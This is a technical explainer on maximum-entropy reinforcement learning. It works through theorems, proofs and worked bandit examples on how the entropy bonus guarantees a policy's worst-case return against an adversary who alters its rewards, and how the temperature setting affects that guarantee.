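# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and provable robustness to adversarial perturbation

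## The claim, and what a robustness proof has to state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, to collect more numerical reward through trial and error. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, also rewards the agent for acting randomly. Researchers value this bonus mainly because it makes agents explore, but many have also suspected that it makes them robust, meaning that they keep working when someone alters the task after training.

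Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, illustrate the idea with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained one controller with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with the entropy bonus, both without obstacles, then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary controller had learned a single route and almost always ran into the barrier, while the MaxEnt controller had learned many routes, some of which went around it.

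This suggests that an agent trained to act as randomly as its task allows will withstand hostile changes to its surroundings. *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems* (Eysenbach, 2021), a plain-language account of the same work, adds a second reason, which is that random actions repeatedly push the agent off course during training and so give it practice at recovering. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) points out that many papers on MaxEnt RL train a random policy but test a deterministic version of it. In such a test, the agent keeps any benefit from practice but loses the advantage of having several routes available.

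The claim depends largely on the perturbation being hostile. Suppose there are k equally good routes and a barrier blocks one of them. If the barrier is placed at random, a controller that always takes the same route gets through with probability 1 − 1/k, and so does one that picks its route at random each time. But if an opponent studies the controller before placing the barrier, the single-route controller fails every time, while the random one still gets through with probability 1 − 1/k. The theorems on MaxEnt RL concern this worst case. Domain randomisation, a common alternative, trains an agent on many varied environments and maximises its average score over them, so the agent may still score very low on a few.

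### Policies, returns and the entropy bonus

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), and dynamics p(s'|s,a), the probability that state s' comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. Given the current state and action, the earlier history does not affect this probability. In the pushing task, the state would include the positions of the arm and the puck, and the action would be a motor command.

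A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps. Some authors instead let the episode run indefinitely and multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at every step has the same effect, so results carry over between the two conventions. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. When the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum, so this objective gives the agent no reason to randomise.

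Policy entropy measures how far it does so. In state s it equals H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is 0 for a deterministic policy and log n for a policy that spreads itself evenly over n actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The MaxEnt objective adds this entropy to the reward at every step:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big]$$

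The weight α is the temperature. As it falls to zero, the ordinary objective returns.

In a problem with only one step and one state, calculus gives the best policy directly. It is the softmax of the rewards:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\exp(r(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(r(a')/\alpha)}$$

With two actions worth 2 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better action 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1 it almost never takes the worse one, and at 10 it takes the two almost equally often. This randomness lowers the agent's average reward. At temperature 1 it earns 1.73 on average, while a deterministic agent would earn 2.

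*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proves that the optimal policy for longer problems is again a softmax, but over a "soft" action value instead of the reward. This value is the immediate reward plus all the reward and entropy that the agent can expect afterwards. Besides randomising its current action, the agent therefore seeks out states where it will have several good options later.

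The effect of the temperature α depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in MaxEnt RL it has the same effect on the best policy as halving α. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, so they devised a method that tunes α automatically until the policy reaches a target entropy.

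Many theorems use a slightly more general objective, which penalises departures from a reference policy π0 by α times the KL divergence, Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)). If π0 is uniform over n actions, the penalty equals α log n minus the entropy bonus. The two objectives then differ by a constant, so they have the same best policy.

### What an adversary can alter

The related-work survey in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) lists four places where a disturbance can enter: the rewards, the dynamics, the agent's observations and its actions. In the pushing task, a heavier puck or a new barrier changes the dynamics. A camera that places the puck a centimetre left of its true position changes the observation, and a motor that jerks the arm sideways changes the action.

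Perturbing an agent's observations and perturbing its dynamics cause harm in different ways. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that a false observation does not change the environment and does harm only if it changes the agent's decision. Altered dynamics put the agent in a different state, and the rest of the trajectory continues from that state.

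An attack on actions is a special case of an attack on dynamics. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study two versions in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*. In one, an adversary replaces the agent's chosen action a with its own action ā with probability κ. In the other, it adds a disturbance to the agent's action. With replacement, the next state follows (1 − κ)p(s'|s,a) + κp(s'|s,ā), which from the agent's side is another set of dynamics.

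Schott and colleagues leave reward perturbations out of their survey because, they argue, an agent uses its reward function only during training, so changing it cannot affect a deployed agent. That is right if robustness means continuing to function. But the reward used in training is often a guess at what the designer wants, especially when it is learned from human judgements. A policy that scores well on every reward function near the guess offers some protection if the guess is wrong, and MaxEnt RL has its cleanest theorem for this kind of protection.

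### The parts of a guarantee

A proof of robustness covers a particular set of altered environments, the robust set, and a number ε, the budget, usually limits its size. Robust optimisation commonly uses rectangular sets, in which the adversary picks the worst case for each state independently of the others. *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues, describes these sets as convenient to compute with. But friction under a puck is roughly one physical quantity, and a rectangular set lets it change abruptly from state to state wherever that would hurt the policy most. The set's size and shape strongly affect how cautious the resulting policy is and how realistic its worst case is, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. Eysenbach and Levine instead limit the average perturbation,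 so their adversary may concentrate the whole budget on a few states.

Very large sets are no better, because an agent that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up with a uniform policy that ignores its task, as Schott and colleagues observe. The softmax formula also tends to a uniform policy as the temperature rises, but this shared limit does not show that MaxEnt policies are the right ones at every intermediate budget.

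A robustness proof also has to state the order of moves. Most of these results are max-min problems, in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary, knowing it, chooses the worst member of the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine use rock-paper-scissors to show why randomness helps. A player who always throws rock loses every round to an opponent who knows it, while a player who throws each hand a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Randomizing no longer helps if the opponent can react to the hand actually thrown. Letting the opponent react amounts to enlarging the robust set from three reward functions, one for each of the opponent's throws, to four, with the fourth making every hand lose.

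The robust set can also change with the policy, as it does in both 2021 theorems. Two policies then face different sets of permitted attacks, and one may have the better guarantee only because its adversary has fewer attacks to choose from.

The level of the guarantee is the return below which the agent cannot fall. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, state theirs exactly. Under a KL penalty it reads, for every altered reward r̃ in the robust set of π,

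$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

The right-hand side involves only the nominal reward, so an engineer can estimate it before deployment. The guarantee may still be too weak to be useful. For example, if rewards are never negative, the return is already known to be at least zero, so guaranteeing a return of at least −5 adds nothing.

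A lower bound on one policy's return does not show that entropy caused it. Showing that requires fixing the robust set and comparing the MaxEnt policy with another policy, such as the one the same training would produce at zero temperature. Suppose, in the earlier example with two actions worth 2 and 1, that an adversary can cut the reward of either action, but not both, by up to c. In the worst case, the deterministic agent gets 2 − c and the softmax agent at temperature 1 gets 1.73 − 0.73c. If c is 0.5, the deterministic agent does better, with 1.50 against 1.37. If c is 2, it gets nothing and the softmax agent gets 0.27. The two returns are equal at c = 1, the gap between the two rewards, so randomising helps only against an adversary strong enough to reverse the order of the actions. Even at c = 2 the softmax agent is not the best available, since choosing each action with equal probability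 would guarantee 0.5. Eysenbach and Levine do not argue that MaxEnt RL is the best robust method.

### An entropy bonus as a minimum over reward changes

Nothing in the MaxEnt objective mentions an adversary. Convex duality is the piece of mathematics that uncovers one. Given a number x(a) for each action, the log-sum-exp function, log Σ exp x(a), is a smoothed version of the maximum. It and negative entropy are convex conjugates, which means that each is the solution of an optimisation problem built from the other. Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in *Convex Optimization*, give the standard proof. Solved for the entropy, the relation is

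$$\mathcal{H}(\pi)=\min_{x}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{x(a)}-\sum_a\pi(a)\,x(a)\Big]$$

Now let x(a) be a cut in reward divided by the temperature, Δr(a)/α, where Δr = r − r̃. Multiplying through by α and adding the expected reward gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)r(a)+\alpha\mathcal{H}(\pi)=\min_{\Delta r}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a)\big(r(a)-\Delta r(a)\big)+\alpha\log\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha}\Big]$$

The left side is the MaxEnt objective for a single step. On the right side, an adversary chooses reward cuts to hurt the agent, and the last term penalizes the adversary for these cuts.

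Suppose the temperature is 1 and a policy takes the first of two actions 90% of the time, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. If the adversary leaves the rewards alone, its penalty is log 2, which puts the agent 0.693 above its expected reward. Cutting the first action's reward by 1 raises the penalty to 1.313 but reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.9, leaving a net gain of 0.413. A cut of 2 leaves 0.327. The adversary's best cut is log 9, about 2.20, which leaves exactly the policy's entropy, 0.325. Beyond that, the penalty grows faster than the damage. Against a fifty-fifty policy, the adversary can do no better than treat both actions alike, and the agent keeps the full 0.693. The entropy bonus is larger for this policy because neither action is a better target than the other.

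Brekelmans and colleagues do the same for a family of penalties and for multi-step problems. Replacing the penalty on reward cuts with a fixed limit on those cuts makes the expression describe a robust set, which gives the theorem on altered rewards.

### From prediction to control

Researchers linked entropy to worst-case performance in forecasting before they did so in reinforcement learning. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, consider a forecaster who announces a probability distribution q for an outcome x and then incurs the log loss −log q(x), which is large if q gave x a small probability. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution P lies in some closed, convex set Γ. Under very general conditions, the forecast that minimises the worst-case expected loss over Γ is the member of Γ with the greatest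 entropy. They credit the result to Flemming Topsøe, who had published it in 1979 to little notice.

The proof is short when Γ consists of all distributions that share a known average τ of some quantity t(x). The maximum-entropy member P* then has the form p*(x) = exp(λ0 + λt(x)) for some constants λ0 and λ. Its expected log loss is therefore −λ0 − λτ under every P in Γ, which equals the entropy of P*. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss when the true distribution is P*, so its worst case is also higher. For example, with three possible outcomes and no other information, a forecast of one third for each has a log loss of log 3, about 1.10 nats, whichever outcome occurs. Any other forecast gives some outcome a probability below one third and has a higher loss when that outcome occurs.

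*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the theorem to sequences of decisions. Its aim was to predict what a person will do next, given known dynamics and average features of that person's past behaviour. Among all policies that reproduce those averages, the one with the most entropy minimises the worst-case log loss of the prediction. This policy has the same recursive softmax form as the MaxEnt policy. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of taxi drivers' routes.

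Deep reinforcement learning researchers adopted maximum-entropy policies and made a broader claim about their robustness. In 2017 Haarnoja and colleagues credited Ziebart's thesis with showing robustness to uncertain dynamics, and suggested that an agent that knows several ways to do a task has more ways to recover from an adversarial perturbation. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used MaxEnt algorithm, states that maximum-entropy policies "are robust in the face of model and estimation errors". It also cites Ziebart and offers no proof of its own.

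The 2010 theorem cannot support that claim, because it assumes the dynamics are known and its adversary chooses the behaviour of the person under observation. Its loss is also wrong for control. If a driver approaches a fork where one branch is a road and the other leads off a cliff, a forecaster who knows nothing about the driver can cap the loss at log 2 by giving each branch a probability of one half, but a controller that steered by the same probabilities would go over the cliff half the time. Grünwald and Dawid show that different loss functions call for different kinds of entropy, so there is no special reason to use Shannon entropy when the loss is a failed task. They also assume that Nature's choice does not depend on the forecaster's, whereas an agent's actions help determine which states it meets next.

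Ziebart's method gives one guarantee about control, which comes from matching feature averages rather than from maximizing entropy. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the measured features, any policy that matches a demonstrator's feature averages earns the same expected return as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. A lower-entropy policy with the same averages would therefore earn the same return.

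Turning the prediction theorem into one about control required adding the task's reward to the game and letting the adversary alter it. Eysenbach and Levine did this in 2019, proving that MaxEnt RL is equivalent to a game against an opponent who chooses the reward function. In 2021 they extended the argument to dynamics.

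## Perturbed rewards: the exact equivalence

The theorem on altered rewards is an exact equality. Fix a policy π, and let an adversary who knows it replace the nominal reward r with r̃ = r − Δr. The adversary may choose any change that satisfies this condition in every state s:

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(\Delta r(a,s)/\alpha\big)\;\le\;1$$

The lowest return that the adversary can force is then the policy's own KL-penalised objective:

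$$\min_{\Delta r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\Delta r(a_t,s_t)\big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big]$$

Under this condition, the adversary can cut the reward of some actions only by raising the reward of others. With no change, the terms on the left of the condition add up to exactly 1. Cutting an action's reward makes its term larger, and raising it makes the term smaller. Because the exponential curves upwards, a cut increases the term by more than a raise of the same size would decrease it. The adversary therefore cannot lower the average reward in a state under π0.

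The condition contains π0 and α but not π, so every policy faces the same adversary. Maximising the KL-penalised objective therefore solves the robust problem exactly for this robust set, giving the policy with the highest worst-case return.

### The proof

Take a single state and drop s from the notation. For any permitted change,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_a\pi(a)\Delta r(a)-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha}}{\pi(a)}\le\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha}\le 0$$

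The equality combines the two sums under one logarithm. The first inequality is Jensen's (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average), and the second follows from the condition on the adversary. Multiplying by α shows that the expected cut is at most α times the KL divergence of π from π0, so no permitted change can reduce the return below the penalised objective.

One change reaches that floor:

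$$\Delta r(a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Putting the worst-case change into the condition gives Σ π(a) = 1, so the adversary has used the whole allowance. The expected cut is exactly α times the KL divergence. The change lowers the reward of every action the agent takes more often than π0 would and raises the reward of those it takes less often. If the agent takes an action twice as often as π0 would, the reward for that action falls by α log 2.

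In a problem with many steps, the same inequality holds in each state. As long as the dynamics stay the same, a fixed policy visits each state with the same probability under r and r̃. Adding up the inequality over those visits, with the discount γ^t, gives the full theorem.

In a one-step problem, a reward change lies outside the robust set when the left side of the condition equals some Z greater than 1. The guarantee then weakens by at most α log Z, and by exactly that much for the policy proportional to π0(a)exp(Δr(a)/α). The condition therefore describes the largest set of reward changes for which the original guarantee holds for every policy. Smaller sets can lead to the same penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues point to one that Esther Derman and colleagues built in 2021, which has the same worst case for a given policy but leaves out many of the changes the condition allows.

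### Who proved which part

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, found the single-step version. They modelled an agent that lacks the resources to evaluate all its options as one that is penalized for departing from a prior policy. They showed that this penalty is equivalent to an imaginary adversary who subtracts an amount C(a) from the reward of each action. The adversary can subtract any amount but incurs its own penalty of Σ π0(a)exp(C(a)/α). The worst-case C(a) is α log(π/π0) plus a constant, α log α, which comes from the scaling of the adversary's penalty and vanishes when α is 1. To cover longer problems, they treat the choice of a whole policy as a single action, which keeps the mathematics short but hides the dynamics.

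In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine proved a multi-step version, in which the MaxEnt objective at temperature 1 equals the worst-case return over all rewards of the form r(s,a) − log q(a|s), where q can be any policy. Apart from the missing reference policy, these are the rewards on the boundary of the robust set, because any change that meets the condition with equality has the form α log(q/π0) for some q.

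Eysenbach and Levine restated this in 2021 as a limit on how much the adversary may change the rewards. They assume finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability, and they limit the total expected change over an episode to a positive constant ε. The worst-case return is then ε below the MaxEnt objective, so the two are equal only if ε = 0.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) gives the most general result, which covers any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Such objectives include imitation learning and bonuses for spreading visits over states. The highest achievable value of the objective equals the outcome of a game in which an adversary picks a reward function and incurs a penalty for it, and the agent then follows the best policy for that reward.

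Brekelmans and colleagues turned the adversary's penalty into the condition at the start of this section. With KL regularization, this penalty in each state is α(Σ π0 exp(Δr/α) − 1). They noticed that it is zero at the worst-case reward change for any policy, so requiring it to be at most zero does not change the minimum. They also derived the worst-case change for many steps and extended the analysis from the KL divergence to a wider family of divergences.

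### A bandit with two arms

A bandit is a problem with one state, in which each action, or arm, gives a reward. The earlier example of two actions worth 2 and 1 is a bandit that Eysenbach and Levine used in 2019. With a uniform π0 and a temperature of 1, the condition on the adversary becomes exp(Δr₁) + exp(Δr₂) ≤ 2. The adversary must therefore cut the first arm's reward by less than log 2, or about 0.693, however much it raises the second arm's reward.

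The softmax policy for these rewards takes arm 1 with probability 0.731 and arm 2 with probability 0.269. The probability of arm 1 is 1.462 times its value under π0, so the worst-case perturbation lowers that arm's reward by log 1.462, or 0.380. The probability of arm 2 is 0.538 times its value under π0, so the same perturbation raises that arm's reward by 0.620. Both arms then have a reward of 1.620, so the agent receives 1.620 whichever arm it takes. The table compares this policy with three others.

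| Probability of arm 1 | Entropy (nats) | Return at nominal rewards | Worst-case rewards, arms 1 and 2 | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.500 | 2 and 1 | 1.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.731 | 1.620 and 1.620 | 1.620 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.900 | 1.412 and 2.609 | 1.532 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.000 | 1.307 and no upper limit | 1.307 |

The policy that always takes arm 1 has the best nominal return and the worst guarantee. It never takes arm 2, so the adversary can raise that arm's reward without increasing the policy's return, which lets it cut arm 1's reward by an amount arbitrarily close to log 2. The uniform policy's guarantee equals its nominal return of 1.5, because no permitted change can lower the average reward under π0. But that is half a point less than always taking arm 1 earns without an adversary, and it is also lower than the softmax policy's guarantee.

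At this temperature, the guarantee improves with entropy up to 0.582 nats and gets worse beyond that. An agent that chooses uniformly at random is less robust against this adversary than one that still prefers the better arm.

Eysenbach and Levine worked the example with plain entropy and no reference policy, which raises every guarantee by log 2. The softmax policy's guarantee becomes 2.313, which is higher than the reward of either arm. This happens because their condition, exp(Δr₁) + exp(Δr₂) ≤ 1, does not allow the adversary to leave the rewards unchanged, and its worst-case change never lowers the reward of any arm. The entropy and KL versions have the same optimal policy. Brekelmans and colleagues recommend the KL version for analysis because its robust set includes the nominal reward and its worst cases include reductions in reward.

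### Indifference at the optimum

In the softmax row of the table, the two arms give the same reward after the adversary has acted. Ortega and Lee proved that this always happens at the optimum of the single-step game. They connected it to a familiar property of Nash equilibria, in which each player is indifferent among the moves it mixes, given the other's strategy.

Their argument is by contradiction. Suppose that arm 1 still had a higher reward than arm 2 after the adversary's best change. The agent's best reply would then be never to take arm 2. Raising the reward of an arm that the agent never takes reduces the adversary's penalty without increasing the agent's expected reward, so the adversary would keep raising arm 2's reward until it exceeded arm 1's.

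For problems with many steps, the comparison between actions has to include what happens afterwards. Let V(s) be the best penalised return that the agent can get from state s onwards, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] be the value of taking action a first. Brekelmans and colleagues show that at the optimum the worst-case change is

$$\Delta r(a,s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

This difference is the action's advantage, the amount by which its value exceeds the value of the state. The adversary subtracts the advantage from the reward, which lowers the reward of good actions and raises that of bad ones. Rearranging the formula gives r̃(s,a) + γE[V(s')] = V(s), so all actions in a state are equally good once future rewards are counted. Husain and colleagues had derived the worst-case reward in this form, starting from state values rather than a policy.

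With a KL penalty, every policy is optimal under the regularised policy's worst-case reward. That reward makes all actions equally good in every state, so any sequence of choices earns V of the starting state. Husain and colleagues prove that the regularised policy is optimal under this reward, and they call this striking. That optimality does not distinguish it from other policies, but its worst case is the highest of any policy.

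Under a suboptimal policy, the agent is no longer indifferent between the arms. The policy in the table that chooses arm 1 with probability 0.9 chooses it too often. The adversary's best response gives arm 1 a reward of 1.412 and arm 2 a reward of 2.609, so an agent that could see the altered rewards would switch to arm 2.

### The grid world and the training experiments

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the many-step theory with a small grid world. An agent moves up, down, left or right, earns 5 for picking up a reward pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. They trained it with tabular Q-learning at three temperatures and a discount factor of 0.99. From each trained policy they computed the worst-case reward change α log(π/π0), with a uniform π0.

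In the square just left of the goal, where the agent's best move was to the right, the adversary cut the reward for moving right and raised the reward for moving up or down towards the water. At the highest temperature the agent could withstand larger cuts, but its guaranteed return was lower. At the lowest temperature the agent behaved almost deterministically and the adversary was weak.

They then checked that the altered value was the same for all four moves in each square, which confirmed that training had found the optimum. The experiment shows what the adversary does and that the formulas hold in a problem with many steps. It does not compare the agent's return under altered rewards with that of an agent trained without the penalty.

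Eysenbach and Levine had tested the worst-case return itself in 2019, on ten bandits with five arms each. Their agent saw only noisy rewards from the arms it pulled. The MaxEnt method converged to the best possible worst-case return. Fictitious play, an older method in which each side repeatedly responds to the other's average past behaviour, failed unless it could also see the rewards of the arms the agent had not pulled. The adversary chose from the set that the theorem describes, so the result mainly confirms that a simple algorithm can reach the optimum from noisy data.

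In a test closer to practice, Husain and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on an altered reward and measured its return under the true one over 1,000 episodes. In Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, the alteration added about 5 wherever the true reward was −5 or lower. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot learns to run, it added about 3 wherever the true reward was zero or negative. In both tasks, some entropy gave a better return than none, but too much made it worse, which happened at a temperature of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah.

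The theorem does not explain this pattern, although it resembles the bandit table. The agent trained on the inflated reward, so that is its nominal reward. Moving to the true reward lowers the reward in some situations without raising it in any others, which violates the condition at every temperature. Better exploration during training could explain the benefit of moderate entropy just as well.

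### What the theorem assumes

Some parts of the result hold for any policy, and others only for the one that exactly maximises the penalised objective.

| Statement | Policies for which it holds |
|---|---|
| The worst-case return equals the KL-penalised objective | Any policy |
| The worst-case change is α log(π/π0) | Any policy that gives every action some probability |
| No other policy has a higher worst-case return | The exact optimum |
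| All actions are equally good under the worst-case reward | The exact optimum |

Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, especially with neural networks, but a small shortfall weakens the guarantee only slightly. If a trained policy's penalised objective is 0.1 below the best possible, its worst-case return is also 0.1 below the best possible. An engineer can therefore use an imperfect policy's own objective to guarantee its worst-case return, without showing that the policy is optimal.

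The requirement that every action have some probability matters little when there are only a few actions. No reward change is exactly the worst for the policy that always takes arm 1, but the adversary can bring that policy's reward arbitrarily close to 1.307. The requirement matters much more with continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, because a uniform π0 gives any single torque a probability of zero. The adversary can then cut the reward of that torque without limit and still satisfy the condition. Deterministic policies therefore have no guarantee, including the deterministic versions of MaxEnt policies that many papers test.

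The dynamics also have to stay fixed, because the proof adds up the cuts over the states that the agent visits.

The most restrictive assumption is that the adversary must offset any cut in reward by raising the reward of another action in the same state. The nominal reward lies on the edge of the robust set, so a cut alone falls outside it. The earlier adversary cut the better action's reward by 0.5 and raised nothing, so the guarantee of 1.620 did not apply and the softmax policy could earn only 1.37. To make the same cut and stay within the set, the adversary would have to raise arm 2's reward to at least 2.046, and the softmax policy would then earn at least 1.647.

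Offsetting is plausible when the designer knows roughly how much reward is available in a state but is unsure which actions should receive it. It is much less plausible when the designer forgot to include a penalty, because the omitted penalty can only lower the reward. The guarantee applies only if the true reward lies in the set, and the training procedure does not check whether it does.

### A guaranteed level of return

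Brekelmans and colleagues describe the guarantee as a form of "zero-shot" generalisation, meaning that it applies to new rewards without further training. They mean only that the policy's return will not fall below the guaranteed level. The policy could still perform very badly under the altered reward.

Suppose the adversary leaves arm 1's reward at 2 and raises arm 2's from 1 to 101, which is permitted because raises have no limit. The softmax policy still takes arm 2 only 27% of the time and earns about 28.6 on average. This is well above the guaranteed 1.620, but an agent that knew the new rewards would earn 101. The adversary can make this shortfall arbitrarily large by raising arm 2's reward further.

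No fixed policy could avoid this, because the robust set includes rewards under which arm 1 is much better and others under which arm 2 is much better. The agent cannot tell which it faces, since it keeps following the policy it learned from the nominal reward. Maximising the worst-case return protects against very low returns. Staying close to the best achievable return under every reward is a separate problem, usually called minimising regret, and generally requires a different policy.

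Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper connects MaxEnt RL to regret in a different setting, where an unknown target is drawn at random from known probabilities p and the agent tries until it succeeds. Its regret is the expected number of attempts. Suppose a cookie is in the left of two jars with probability 0.8 and in the right with probability 0.2, and the agent picks a jar on each attempt without remembering earlier failures. If it always looks in the left jar, it risks searching forever. If it chooses each jar in proportion to its probability, it needs 2 attempts on average. The best policy chooses in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, so it looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. MaxEnt RL at temperature 1 finds this policy if the reward for each jar is ½ log p. Randomness helps here because the agent gets repeated attempts at a target that no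 adversary has chosen.

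## Whether a higher temperature protects against more reward changes

Published analyses disagree about whether a higher temperature protects a policy against more reward changes. In 2019 Eysenbach and Levine found that raising the temperature shrinks the set of reward functions a policy is robust to, a result they called somewhat surprising. They repeated the argument in an appendix to their 2021 paper. Brekelmans and colleagues found that raising the temperature enlarges the set. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but their proof concerns a bonus for state entropy, which measures how widely the agent spreads its visits over states.

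The calculations are correct. Eysenbach and Levine analyse a raw entropy bonus, while Brekelmans and colleagues analyse a KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy. At each step the two terms differ by α log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. In the two-armed bandit, this constant does not change what the agent does, but it reverses the answer to whether a higher temperature enlarges the robust set.

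### The constant α log |A|

With a raw entropy bonus and a finite number of actions, the adversary's reward cuts must satisfy this condition in each state:

$$\sum_a \exp\!\big(\Delta r(a)/\alpha\big)\;\le\;1$$

As in the earlier bandit, the adversary can then only raise rewards, and the training reward lies outside the robust set.

As the temperature rises, the condition becomes harder to meet, because the adversary has to raise the rewards by more. Suppose the adversary raises the reward of both arms of a bandit by 1. The sum is then 0.27 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.74 at 1 and 1.21 at 2, so the condition allows this change at the two lower temperatures but not at the highest. Eysenbach and Levine found this same shrinkage in the set of allowed changes.

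Subtracting α log |A| from the bonus replaces the 1 on the right of the condition with |A|, which restores the KL set, with the training reward on its edge. This set grows with temperature. To see why, take a change that meets the new condition at temperature α₁, and let α₂ be higher. Each exp(Δr/α₂) equals exp(Δr/α₁) raised to the power α₁/α₂, which is less than 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such powers is at most the power of the average:

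$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha_2}\;\le\;\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\Delta r(a)/\alpha_1}\Big)^{\alpha_1/\alpha_2}\;\le\;1$$

Any change that the condition allows at the lower temperature is therefore allowed at the higher one too.

The two sets have the same shape, because adding α log |A| to every reward function in the KL set gives the raw-entropy set. A higher temperature enlarges that shape, but it also shifts the raw-entropy set further upwards, and the shift outweighs the growth. As Brekelmans and colleagues point out, the robust set is sensitive to the exact form of the objective, even when two forms lead to the same policy.

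Eysenbach and Levine came close to this resolution. They also asked which other reward functions a robust set contains if it has to contain a particular one, r′. They answered inconsistently, describing the high-temperature set as narrower but then concluding that a higher temperature gives robustness to more reward functions at once. The conclusion is right if the designer lowers every training reward by α log |A|, which puts r′ on the edge of the set and produces the KL set around r′. Brekelmans and colleagues noticed that Eysenbach and Levine's plot for this question matches their own.

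The constant leaves the best policy unchanged if every state has the same number of actions and the agent cannot influence the length of the episode, but it can change the best policy in other tasks. Suppose an agent can either stop and collect a reward of 1 or continue to one last step with 100 actions, none of which gives any reward. At a temperature of 1, a raw entropy bonus makes the last step worth log 100, about 4.6, so the agent continues 97% of the time. Under a KL penalty to the uniform policy, the last step is worth 0 and the agent continues 27% of the time.

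With continuous actions, the length of the action range replaces |A|. For a motor command between −10 and 10, the constant is α log 20. Rescaling the command to run from 0 to 0.5 makes the constant negative, which puts the training reward inside the raw-entropy set. So whether that set includes the training reward can depend on the units of the action, which is another reason to prefer the KL version.

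### The bandit at three temperatures

In the bandit with rewards 2 and 1, the adversary in the KL version cannot lower either arm's reward by α log 2 or more, no matter how much it raises the other's. The table gives this limit and the softmax policy's returns at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Return at nominal rewards | Limit on the cut to one arm | Guaranteed return, KL penalty | Guaranteed return, raw entropy |
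|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.881 | 0.35 | 1.717 | 2.063 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 0.69 | 1.620 | 2.313 |
| 2 | 1.622 | 1.39 | 1.562 | 2.948 |

Under the KL penalty, a higher temperature protects against more reward changes but guarantees a lower return, whereas with raw entropy it protects against fewer changes and guarantees a higher return. Broader protection comes with a lower guarantee in both versions, so the size of the set of reward changes is not enough to judge which temperature is better.

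Brekelmans and colleagues show that the optimal policy's guarantee under a KL penalty lies between the average reward under the reference policy and the best available reward. Here it falls from 2 towards 1.5 as the temperature rises. The raw-entropy guarantee is not capped at the best available reward.

If an adversary cuts arm 1's reward by 0.5, the cut exceeds the limit at a temperature of 0.5, and no raise to arm 2 can compensate for it. At a temperature of 1, the attack stays within the limit if the adversary raises arm 2 by at least 1.05. At a temperature of 2, a raise of 0.67 is enough, so the higher temperature protects against a harsher version of the attack.

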